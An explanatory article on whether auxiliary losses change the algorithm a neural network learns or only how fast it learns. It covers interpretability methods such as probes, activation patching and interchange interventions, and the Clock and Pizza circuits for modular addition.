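# Whether auxiliary training objectives change the mechanism a model learns or only how fast it learns

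## What is an auxiliary objective, and what would it mean for it to change the mechanism?

An auxiliary objective, or auxiliary loss, is an extra term that developers add to the loss a neural network is trained to minimise. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training lowers it by adjusting the network's weights in many small steps. The main loss scores the task itself, while an auxiliary loss scores something else, such as how well the network predicts an intermediate running sum. Developers usually drop the extra term after training and judge the network on the main task alone. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes auxiliary learning as a sub-field of multi-task learning, the training of one network on several tasks, in which only the primary task counts. The other tasks serve to regularise training, which means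 keeping the network from fitting the quirks of its training data.

Researchers usually justify auxiliary objectives by pointing to better scores, but a better score has two possible explanations. The network may have learned the same way of computing its answers with less training, or it may have learned a different way. If it learned a different way, then on inputs unlike the training data it could behave differently from a network trained without the auxiliary objective.

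The image classifier GoogLeNet shows how hard it is to tell from accuracy scores whether an auxiliary objective changes the mechanism. Its designers attached small side classifiers to intermediate layers to send useful training signals to the lower layers and so speed up learning. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reported that the side classifiers did not speed up early learning. Networks with and without them trained almost identically until both were accurate, and only near the end did the network with side classifiers become slightly more accurate. Removing the lower of the two side classifiers did not hurt performance. The paper concluded that they act as a regulariser. The accuracy curves don't show whether the two networks recognised images in different ways.

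### How the extra term reaches the weights

In its simplest form the combined loss is

L = L_main + λ·L_aux

where λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. The network has shared weights θ, which feed both losses, and usually a separate output "head" for each loss. *Sample-Level Weighting for Multi-Task Learning with Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) gives the general version, with one coefficient per task and parameters that divide into shared and task-specific ones. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the shared weights the step is

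θ ← θ − η(g_main + λ·g_aux)

where η is the learning rate and g_main and g_aux are the gradients of the two losses with respect to θ. The main head receives only the main gradient, and the auxiliary head only the auxiliary one. The extra loss can therefore influence the network's answers only through θ, and whatever it has done to θ stays there after the auxiliary head is gone.

For a small learning rate, one such step lowers the main loss by about η(‖g_main‖² + λ·g_main·g_aux). The second term is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the auxiliary loss speeds up the main task. If they point in opposing directions, the auxiliary loss slows the main task down or sets it back. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proposes applying the auxiliary gradient only when following it would also lower the main loss.

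Once the network fits its training data, the main gradient g_main is close to zero, so nearly all of each weight update comes from the auxiliary gradient λ·g_aux. If many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, the auxiliary loss can move the network from one to another while the main loss hardly changes.

The extra term can take many forms, among them these:

- An intermediate target is a training label for a value that arises on the way to the answer. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers while extra linear heads predicted the running sum behind each digit of the product.
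- Process supervision gives feedback on the steps of a solution, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) applies it to reasoning that a language model carries out in hidden vectors: during training a decoder has to turn each vector into the text of the matching step, and at inference the decoder is gone.
- Multi-token prediction trains a language model to predict several future tokens (words or pieces of words) at once from the same prefix, where ordinary next-token prediction covers only the next one.
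- Losses against shortcuts penalise a network for relying on features that its developers consider irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the sensitivity of a classifier's output to the parts of the input that an annotator had marked.

### Outputs, algorithm and weights

Two trained networks can differ in their outputs, in the algorithm that produces those outputs, or only in the weights that implement the algorithm. For example, insertion sort and merge sort return the same list for every input but use different algorithms, while merge sort in Python and merge sort in C differ only in implementation. These levels resemble the three that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and their physical realisation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku,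 Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and places weights and artificial neurons at the lowest.

A mechanism, which belongs to the middle level, is the algorithm a trained network carries out, described by which internal quantities it computes and how later ones depend on earlier ones. A circuit is the set of parts, such as attention heads and layers, that implement a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in much the same way. There, a mechanism is the organisation of activations and transformations behind a behaviour, and a circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that describes the mechanism.

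Different weights alone do not show that two networks learned different mechanisms. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights without changing any computation, and two training runs from different random starts almost never end with the same weights. Researchers disagree about how much further to abstract. Those who studied networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) disagreed about whether the networks had all learned the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction, and finds one abstract algorithm behind circuits that look different. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that the field has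 no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and propose calling two interpretations equivalent when all their possible implementations are equivalent. A claim that an auxiliary objective changed the mechanism therefore needs to state its level of description, because networks that differ in their details can still match at a more abstract level.

Outputs on familiar data reveal little about the algorithm. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ systematically from the training inputs, reveal more, because two rules that agree on the training data may give different outputs on them. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but isn't the intended one. Ross and colleagues created an example by adding a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but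 was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% on the test without the squares. Even OOD inputs cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same output for every input, as the two sorting programs do, so researchers also study a network's activations. They use probes to read quantities from the activations, and activation patching to swap activations between inputs.

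Timing also complicates the comparison. In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, so a difference between two networks at one point in training may disappear later.

### Four things an auxiliary objective might do

It might bring the network to the same mechanism sooner. This was the hope behind GoogLeNet's side classifiers, and a close relative of it has an exact theory. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" with two outputs, one main and one auxiliary. Both outputs come from the same teacher, so the auxiliary loss leaves the best solution exactly where it was. What it changes is how closely the student settles around that solution when the training labels are noisy. In their linear case, with equal noise on both outputs and a small learning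 rate, the auxiliary loss multiplies the remaining error by

1 − ρ²·λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two tasks and the main loss has weight 1. The best λ is √2 − 1, about 0.41, whatever the correlation. Even for perfectly correlated tasks the gain then stops at about 17%, and above λ = 1 the auxiliary loss does harm. A better score here is real and involves no new mechanism.

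Alternatively, several mechanisms fit the training data, and the auxiliary objective leads the network to learn a different one than it would with ordinary training. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random start. With an added penalty on sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

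A third possibility is that ordinary training finds no good solution within the available budget. In the multiplication task of Bai and colleagues, a two-layer transformer trained with the main loss alone got about 1% of products right, and it was no more accurate after 60 passes through the data than after 13. The same architecture reached 99% when the running sum was added as an intermediate target. Milanesio and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale, where some unlucky starting weights reached the solution only with the auxiliary task. In such cases, no finite experiment can entirely exclude the possibility that the ordinary network would have found the same solution with, say, a hundred times more training, which would make the auxiliary loss a very large speed-up.

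Finally, the target may have no effect on the answer. The network may fail to fit it, for instance because λ is too small, or may fit it in activations that do not affect the answer. Networks often contain readable information that they do not use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Linear probes could read many task variables from the networks' internal states, but removing the directions the probes had found did about as much damage as removing random ones. Although that experiment involved no auxiliary loss, it is relevant because a linear auxiliary head is a probe trained along with the network, and its success shows only that the quantity can be read from the activations.

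A model can also use a target it was trained to produce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained seven-billion-parameter language models to write down a running state after each of a series of moves. They then altered the internal value of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of test cases, versus about 2% for comparable random edits.

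### An example with two weights

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show most of this. Let

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and let every training example have x1 = x2 = 1 and the correct answer y = 1. The main loss is (w1 + w2 − 1)², and every pair of weights that sums to 1 brings it to zero. The data thus allow infinitely many solutions, among them (1/2, 1/2), which averages the inputs, and (1, 0), which copies the first and ignores the second.

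Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to the weights (1/2, 1/2) at any learning rate η below 0.5, and the rate changes only how many steps this takes. The two inputs are always equal, so the two weights always have equal gradients and stay equal throughout training. Each update multiplies the remaining error in the output by 1 − 4η. The error falls below 1% after 44 steps with a learning rate of 0.025, after 7 steps with 0.125, and after one step with 0.25. Rates between 0.25 and 0.5 overshoot and oscillate before converging, and rates of 0.5 or more do not converge.

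*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that plain gradient descent on linear models with squared loss converges to the solution nearest its starting point, whatever the step size, provided it reaches a solution at all. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest weights, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) proves for a small enough fixed learning rate. Some other training methods lack this property. Gunasekar and colleagues give a two-weight example in which natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights, reaches different solutions for different step sizes. A change that seems to affect only training speed can therefore also change what a model learns.

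Adding the auxiliary loss w2², with any positive λ, makes (1, 0) the only point where both terms are zero, and training converges there, though sometimes slowly. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.125, the main loss falls below one hundred-thousandth within a dozen steps, while the weights are still close to (1/2, 1/2). From there, w2 takes about 550 steps to halve and more than 3,000 to drop below 0.01. Judged by the main loss alone, training would seem finished long before the model changed its rule.

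The two models give the same outputs on the training data. On the new input (1, −1), where x1 and x2 differ for the first time, the model with weights (1/2, 1/2) outputs 0 and the model with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.

The example can also show an idle target. Give the model a hidden unit h = v1·x1 + v2·x2 that has its own weights and no connection to y, and train h to match some target. The gradient of this extra loss with respect to w1 and w2 is zero, so they still end at (1/2, 1/2), and the output on (1, −1) is still 0. A probe would easily recover the target from h. The only outcome the example cannot show is the unreachable solution, because the main loss has no suboptimal points where gradient descent could get stuck.

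The penalty w2² also adds information about the task. On the input (0, 1) the model outputs w2, so penalising w2² is the same as adding a training example with input (0, 1) and answer 0. The two inputs were equal throughout the original data, which therefore gave no grounds for preferring one solution to another. Since (1, −1) equals (1, 1) minus twice (0, 1), any linear model that fits both the original data and the added example must output 1 on (1, −1). Annotators who mark irrelevant pixels supply the same kind of information. A running sum is a milder case because it follows from the digits by a fixed rule, but the label still identifies which of countless possible quantities is worth computing. Comparing training with and without an auxiliary loss therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the information in its labels. A fairer control is a network that receives the same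 information in the form of ordinary training examples. In the two-weight model, that control ends at exactly the same weights as the penalised model, (1, 0).

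## How can one tell that two trained networks compute differently?

Anyone can see which rule a model with two weights has learned, but nobody can do this for a model with millions, so researchers infer the rule from indirect evidence. They decode quantities from the activations, overwrite activations to see how the output changes, check which positions the attention heads attend to, and study the network's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

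Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used all four methods on one task. Their language models read a series of reshuffles of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Before looking inside the models, they listed several algorithms that could do this and worked out what traces each would leave. A sequential algorithm applies one reshuffle per layer. An "associative" algorithm merges neighbouring reshuffles in pairs, then merges the results. The span it covers doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 reshuffles.

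### Probes

A probe is a small, often linear model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations and then tested on new inputs. Li and colleagues trained probes at each layer to predict the order of the objects. The share of positions where the probe succeeds should rise steadily with depth if the network uses the sequential algorithm, and double with each layer if it uses the associative algorithm. In the trained models, the share rose roughly exponentially.

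A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the information, as the idle hidden unit in the two-weight example showed. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a non-linear form. Probes are especially poor for comparing networks trained with and without an intermediate target, because the auxiliary loss trains one of them to encode the target that the probe tests for.

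### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted input that differs in one respect, such as the first reshuffle, and records the most probable answer to each, y and y′. The researcher then reruns the corrupted input, but replaces some activations with their values from the clean run. If the output moves towards y, the rest of the network was using something in those activations.

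To measure the shift, Li and colleagues start from the logit difference, the gap in log-probability between the two answers:

LD = log p(y) − log p(y′)

The normalised logit difference then places the patched run on a scale between the corrupted run and the clean one:

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value near 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a value near 1 means that it restored the clean answer.

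Suppose the network gives y a probability of 0.8 and y′ a probability of 0.1 on the clean input, and the reverse on the corrupted one. The logit differences are ln 8, about 2.08, and −2.08. If a patch changes the probabilities to 0.6 for y and 0.3 for y′, the logit difference becomes ln 2, about 0.69, and the NLD is (0.69 + 2.08) / (2.08 + 2.08), or about 0.67. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 would give the same NLD, although the network would put 91% of its probability on other answers. Researchers therefore need to look at the full output as well as the NLD.

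The result also depends on what replaces the original activations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two common choices, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs, and finds that they give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input and uses a hypothesis about the network's algorithm to predict the exact output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output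 should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis is fully confirmed only if such predictions hold for all pairs of inputs. In practice, researchers usually sample pairs and report the share of correct predictions, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A single pair of inputs can fail to distinguish two hypotheses. A network that computed y + z first would also output 12 after a swap of that sum, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the two hypotheses predict different outputs, 12 and 13. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares such hypotheses on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after training it to add three numbers. The hypothesis that the model adds all three numbers at once, with no partial sums, had perfect accuracy at every layer. A hypothesis may therefore score high because it claims little about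 the intermediate steps.

Geiger and colleagues also compared two networks trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. Interchange interventions showed that BERT, a pretrained language model, had partly learned the structure of a tree-shaped logical algorithm, while a simpler recurrent network had not. However, BERT got 88% of the test cases right and the recurrent network only 46%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the recurrent network learned a different mechanism or failed to learn the task.

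### Attention patterns and errors

Some of Li and colleagues' models matched the associative algorithm. The rest first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd (its parity), which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the exact order by merging.

The two groups also differed in their attention patterns. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and their weights show which positions each head reads from. In the parity group, some early-layer heads attended to reshuffles with odd parity, which a network has to count to get the parity of the whole series, while the other group had no such heads. Attention weights do not show whether later layers use what a head has read, and Barez and colleagues recount that early studies of attention in transformers led to a debate over whether attention is enough to explain a model's internal workings.

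Errors on unfamiliar inputs can help show whether two networks compute differently, even without access to their internals. Li and colleagues recorded the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In the associative group, accuracy on parity and on the exact order dropped at the same length. In the other group, parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than order did, as one would expect if the network computes parity separately. A difference in outputs proves that two networks compute different functions, but they may still use the same algorithm with different precision. A distinctive error, such as the right parity with the wrong order, is therefore better evidence of different algorithms than a gap in accuracy.

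Probing and patching always agree on which group a model belongs to. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the traces as "necessary, but not sufficient" for an algorithm. Missing traces rule the algorithm out, but a model that has them might use another algorithm that leaves the same traces.

### When several algorithms pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network can pass testing. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a", which involve different intermediate values.

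Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions would confirm either one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

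As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. An auxiliary target might have the same effect by leaving the network less spare capacity, so a drop in the number of valid interpretations would not show that the main task's mechanism had changed.

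Interchange interventions rely on a map that translates activations into the variables of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. They obtained 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, in a task that involved completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. Running the same test on an untrained network is a useful check, because if that network passes, the test cannot distinguish mechanisms.

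A further problem in larger models is that search algorithms can find different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia open language models, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition found different circuits. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct tests confirmed that six of these models used different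 components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the evidence for a circuit changes between defensible methods of analysis, and that the alternative circuits it identified do not function interchangeably. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high. Researchers therefore need to check how much circuits vary between repeated searches, and whether each circuit works under the other's conditions, before treating two circuits as two mechanisms.

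These results weaken the claim that a network uses a particular algorithm more than they weaken the claim that two networks differ. If the same intervention has the predicted effect in only one of two networks, the networks differ in that respect, even if many algorithms fit each of them. But the other network may hold the same value in a place or form that the researcher did not test. The evidence that the networks compute differently is stronger when each passes a test that the other fails.

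### Comparing networks without interpreting them

One network can have many valid interpretations, so Sun and Toneva compare sets of networks. They define two interpretations as equivalent if both correctly describe the same networks.

Their test, Congruity, compares two networks without first working out what either does:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
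2. Measure how well linear maps can convert the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Repeat both checks n times with new variants, and let s be the number of times the answer is yes.

The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the number of yes answers in the 2n checks. If the two networks are indistinguishable, about half the answers are yes, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If every answer is yes, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

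To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Four sort the list and then inspect it, while the other two look for duplicates. A compiler turned each program into a transformer. For each transformer, Sun and Toneva trained 100 new networks of various sizes to respond to interventions as it does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks (2021)* similarly uses interchange interventions in training to give a network the structure of a chosen algorithm.

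All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were nearly the same. Networks that shared an algorithm had high Congruity scores. The average score was 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

Sun and Toneva then applied the test to pretrained models completing sentences with the right name, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and it remains unclear why.

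The test requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and the choice of interventions on those components sets the level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two networks with the same outputs on the task would count as equivalent, so some such choice is unavoidable. A low score shows that two networks differ, but not how. An auxiliary target that the network never uses for its answer could lower the score by adding information to the activations, unless the variants remove that information.

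### Why different weights are weak evidence

Weights are easy to compare, but reordering a layer's hidden units changes them without changing the computation. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared weights after training language models on "auxiliary views", which are extra texts that present a document's contents as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. The models learn from these texts by ordinary next-token prediction, with no auxiliary loss. In one experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on questions that required combining facts was 41.7% after training on a document and its paraphrases, and 49.2% when auxiliary views replaced some of that text.

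Lee and colleagues then measured how far the weights in each layer had moved from the original model. Training with auxiliary views changed layers 16 to 24 less, and the middle and final layers more, than training on the document alone. The researchers suggest that the model had encoded the knowledge in a more general form. The better answers are consistent with that, but the weight measurements show only how much each layer changed. Different texts could easily move different weights even if the model retrieved facts in the same way.

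### What a fair comparison needs

Two networks can also differ by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On familiar kinds of sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models that did better on these pairs as using syntax and the others as using something like a bag of words, which ignores word order. In the reshuffling task, Li and colleagues found that the order of the training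 data alone could determine which of the two mechanisms a model learned.

Comparing networks trained with and without an auxiliary loss requires many random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose ordinary training leads to either of two mechanisms equally often and the loss has no effect. One network trained with the loss and one trained without it will still differ half the time, but the chance that ten networks trained with the loss all learn a mechanism named in advance is only 1 in 1,024.

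Several other controls help to isolate the effect of an auxiliary loss:

- Both groups should have the same compute budget. Extra output heads and longer targets take additional computation, so an equal number of training steps may favour the auxiliary group. Because of grokking, it also helps to keep training both groups well after they fit the data, to see whether the difference lasts.
- Both groups should perform equally well on the training distribution. Otherwise the comparison may be between a network that has learned the task and one that has not, as with BERT and the recurrent network.
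- Some networks should train on a placebo target, which has the same form as the real one but no useful content, such as the random tokens that Li and colleagues used. If the placebo has the same effect as the real target, the content of the target is not the cause.
- If the target adds information about the task, a baseline should receive the same information, as in the two-weight example. Lee and colleagues ran a related check on their training texts. They gave every group the same number of tokens about the documents and counted how often the answers to the test questions appeared in each kind of text. The answers were less frequent in the auxiliary views than in the originals or the paraphrases, so simple repetition of the answers could not explain the improvement.

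## When training changes make a network generalise sooner, is the final circuit the same?

Grokking on modular addition is the best available test of whether a training change affects only how fast a network learns. A network can fit its training data thousands of passes before it generalises, and several interventions shorten or remove this delay. Researchers also know in detail what the trained network computes, so they can check whether networks that generalise early have the same circuit as those that generalise late.

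In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those pairs within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data) but took around 10,000 to answer the remaining pairs correctly.

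The task has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so two fully accurate networks give the same answer to every input. Determining whether they use the same circuit therefore requires examining their internals.

### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that their network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P, so that the number a corresponds to the angle wa. The algorithm has four steps:

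1. The embedding, a table with one vector for each input number, converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of neurons that follows them, combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This needs no further multiplication of activations, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights.
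4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies to get a score, or logit, for each c, and the highest score wins.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

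A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also tested the algorithm by deleting frequencies from the logits. Deleting the five frequencies destroyed performance, while deleting all the others reduced the test loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between seeds. Two networks can therefore use different frequencies and still count as having the same mechanism.

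### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to track the circuit during training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits, and it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to solve the task. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data with the key frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

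The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The test loss dropped sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, removed the rest of the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar clean-up in two-layer networks, where weight decay removes the frequencies that the final solution does not need.

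*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds traces of the algorithm even in networks that never generalise. In one experiment, wrong training labels kept accuracy at 0.40%. The researchers read the phases of the waves in the network's weights, built an idealised network with the same phases, and got 95.8% accuracy. The noisy weights therefore contained nearly all the phases the algorithm needs. But the researchers supplied the idealised network's clean waves, so the result does not show that the original network was using the algorithm.

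An intervention that only accelerated the clean-up would make test accuracy rise sooner without changing the circuit. One that acted earlier, while the circuit was forming, could favour a different circuit. The test accuracy curve might look the same in both cases.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with P = 59 and reported a second algorithm. They call the one found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. The other, the Pizza, also places the numbers on a circle but then averages the two vectors:

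(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average points along a line that depends on a + b, at half the angle the network needs. Its length depends on a − b, and its sign can be positive or negative, so pairs with the same answer fall in two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the algorithm its name. The network then takes absolute values, which remove the sign, and uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to double the angle. The logits of the two algorithms for one frequency are:

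- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU neurons (neurons that output zero for negative inputs).

With a single circle, the Pizza fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other, because the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is then |cos 90°| = 0 and every answer gets the same score. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. Networks use several circles with different frequencies, which compensates for this because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with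 three, while their Clock network reached 100% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Gradient symmetricity is high when small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits in the same way, as they should in a Pizza. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the correct answer's logit that remains when the difference between the inputs, a − b, is held fixed, so it should be low in a Pizza. The Pizza network scored 99% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while the Clock network scored 33% and 0.85.

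The Pizza network had constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, while the Clock network had ordinary learned attention. To study the range between them, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the "attention rate". As α increased from 0 to 1, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher rate. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy, so an architectural change had apparently altered the algorithm without affecting the score. The comparison left out many networks, however, because the embeddings formed circles in only about a third of the one-layer transformers. The others used solutions that Zhong and colleagues explored only briefly.

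### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with constant and learned attention implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the signals entering the MLP neurons would depend only on a + b and would lie on a circle. In hundreds of trained networks, most neurons instead received a simple sum of two waves,

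cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

with φ and φ′ nearly equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that when the phases are equal, the signals form a filled disc, the shape that the Pizza's averaging produces. Independent phases give a torus, the surface of a ring, which some networks without attention learn, and the disc is a flattened projection of it. They also examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the signals of a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the shape was a disc.

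This is strong evidence against a pure Clock, but weaker evidence that the type of attention makes no difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measures and compared the architectures using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. On gradient symmetricity, the distance between constant and learned attention was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar pair of architectures. On distance irrelevance, it was 0.21, compared with 1.25. Individual networks with constant and learned attention overlapped on both measures, but the two groups clearly differed. With learned attention, a few neurons also received a component that depends on the sum a + b, which requires some multiplication.

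The logits support the same conclusion. In a pure Pizza, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| varies so much that the Clock formula can explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the logits' variance. The formula explained 95% in the network of Nanda and colleagues, which had learned attention. Most plausibly, learned attention produces a circuit between the Clock and the Pizza, with a Pizza-like first stage and outputs that depend less on a − b.

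The difference disappears at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any number below 91. Remainders of 3 and 10, for example, identify the number 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of P. This description is meant to cover both Clock and Pizza circuits, so a training change could alter much of the circuit and still preserve the "algorithm".

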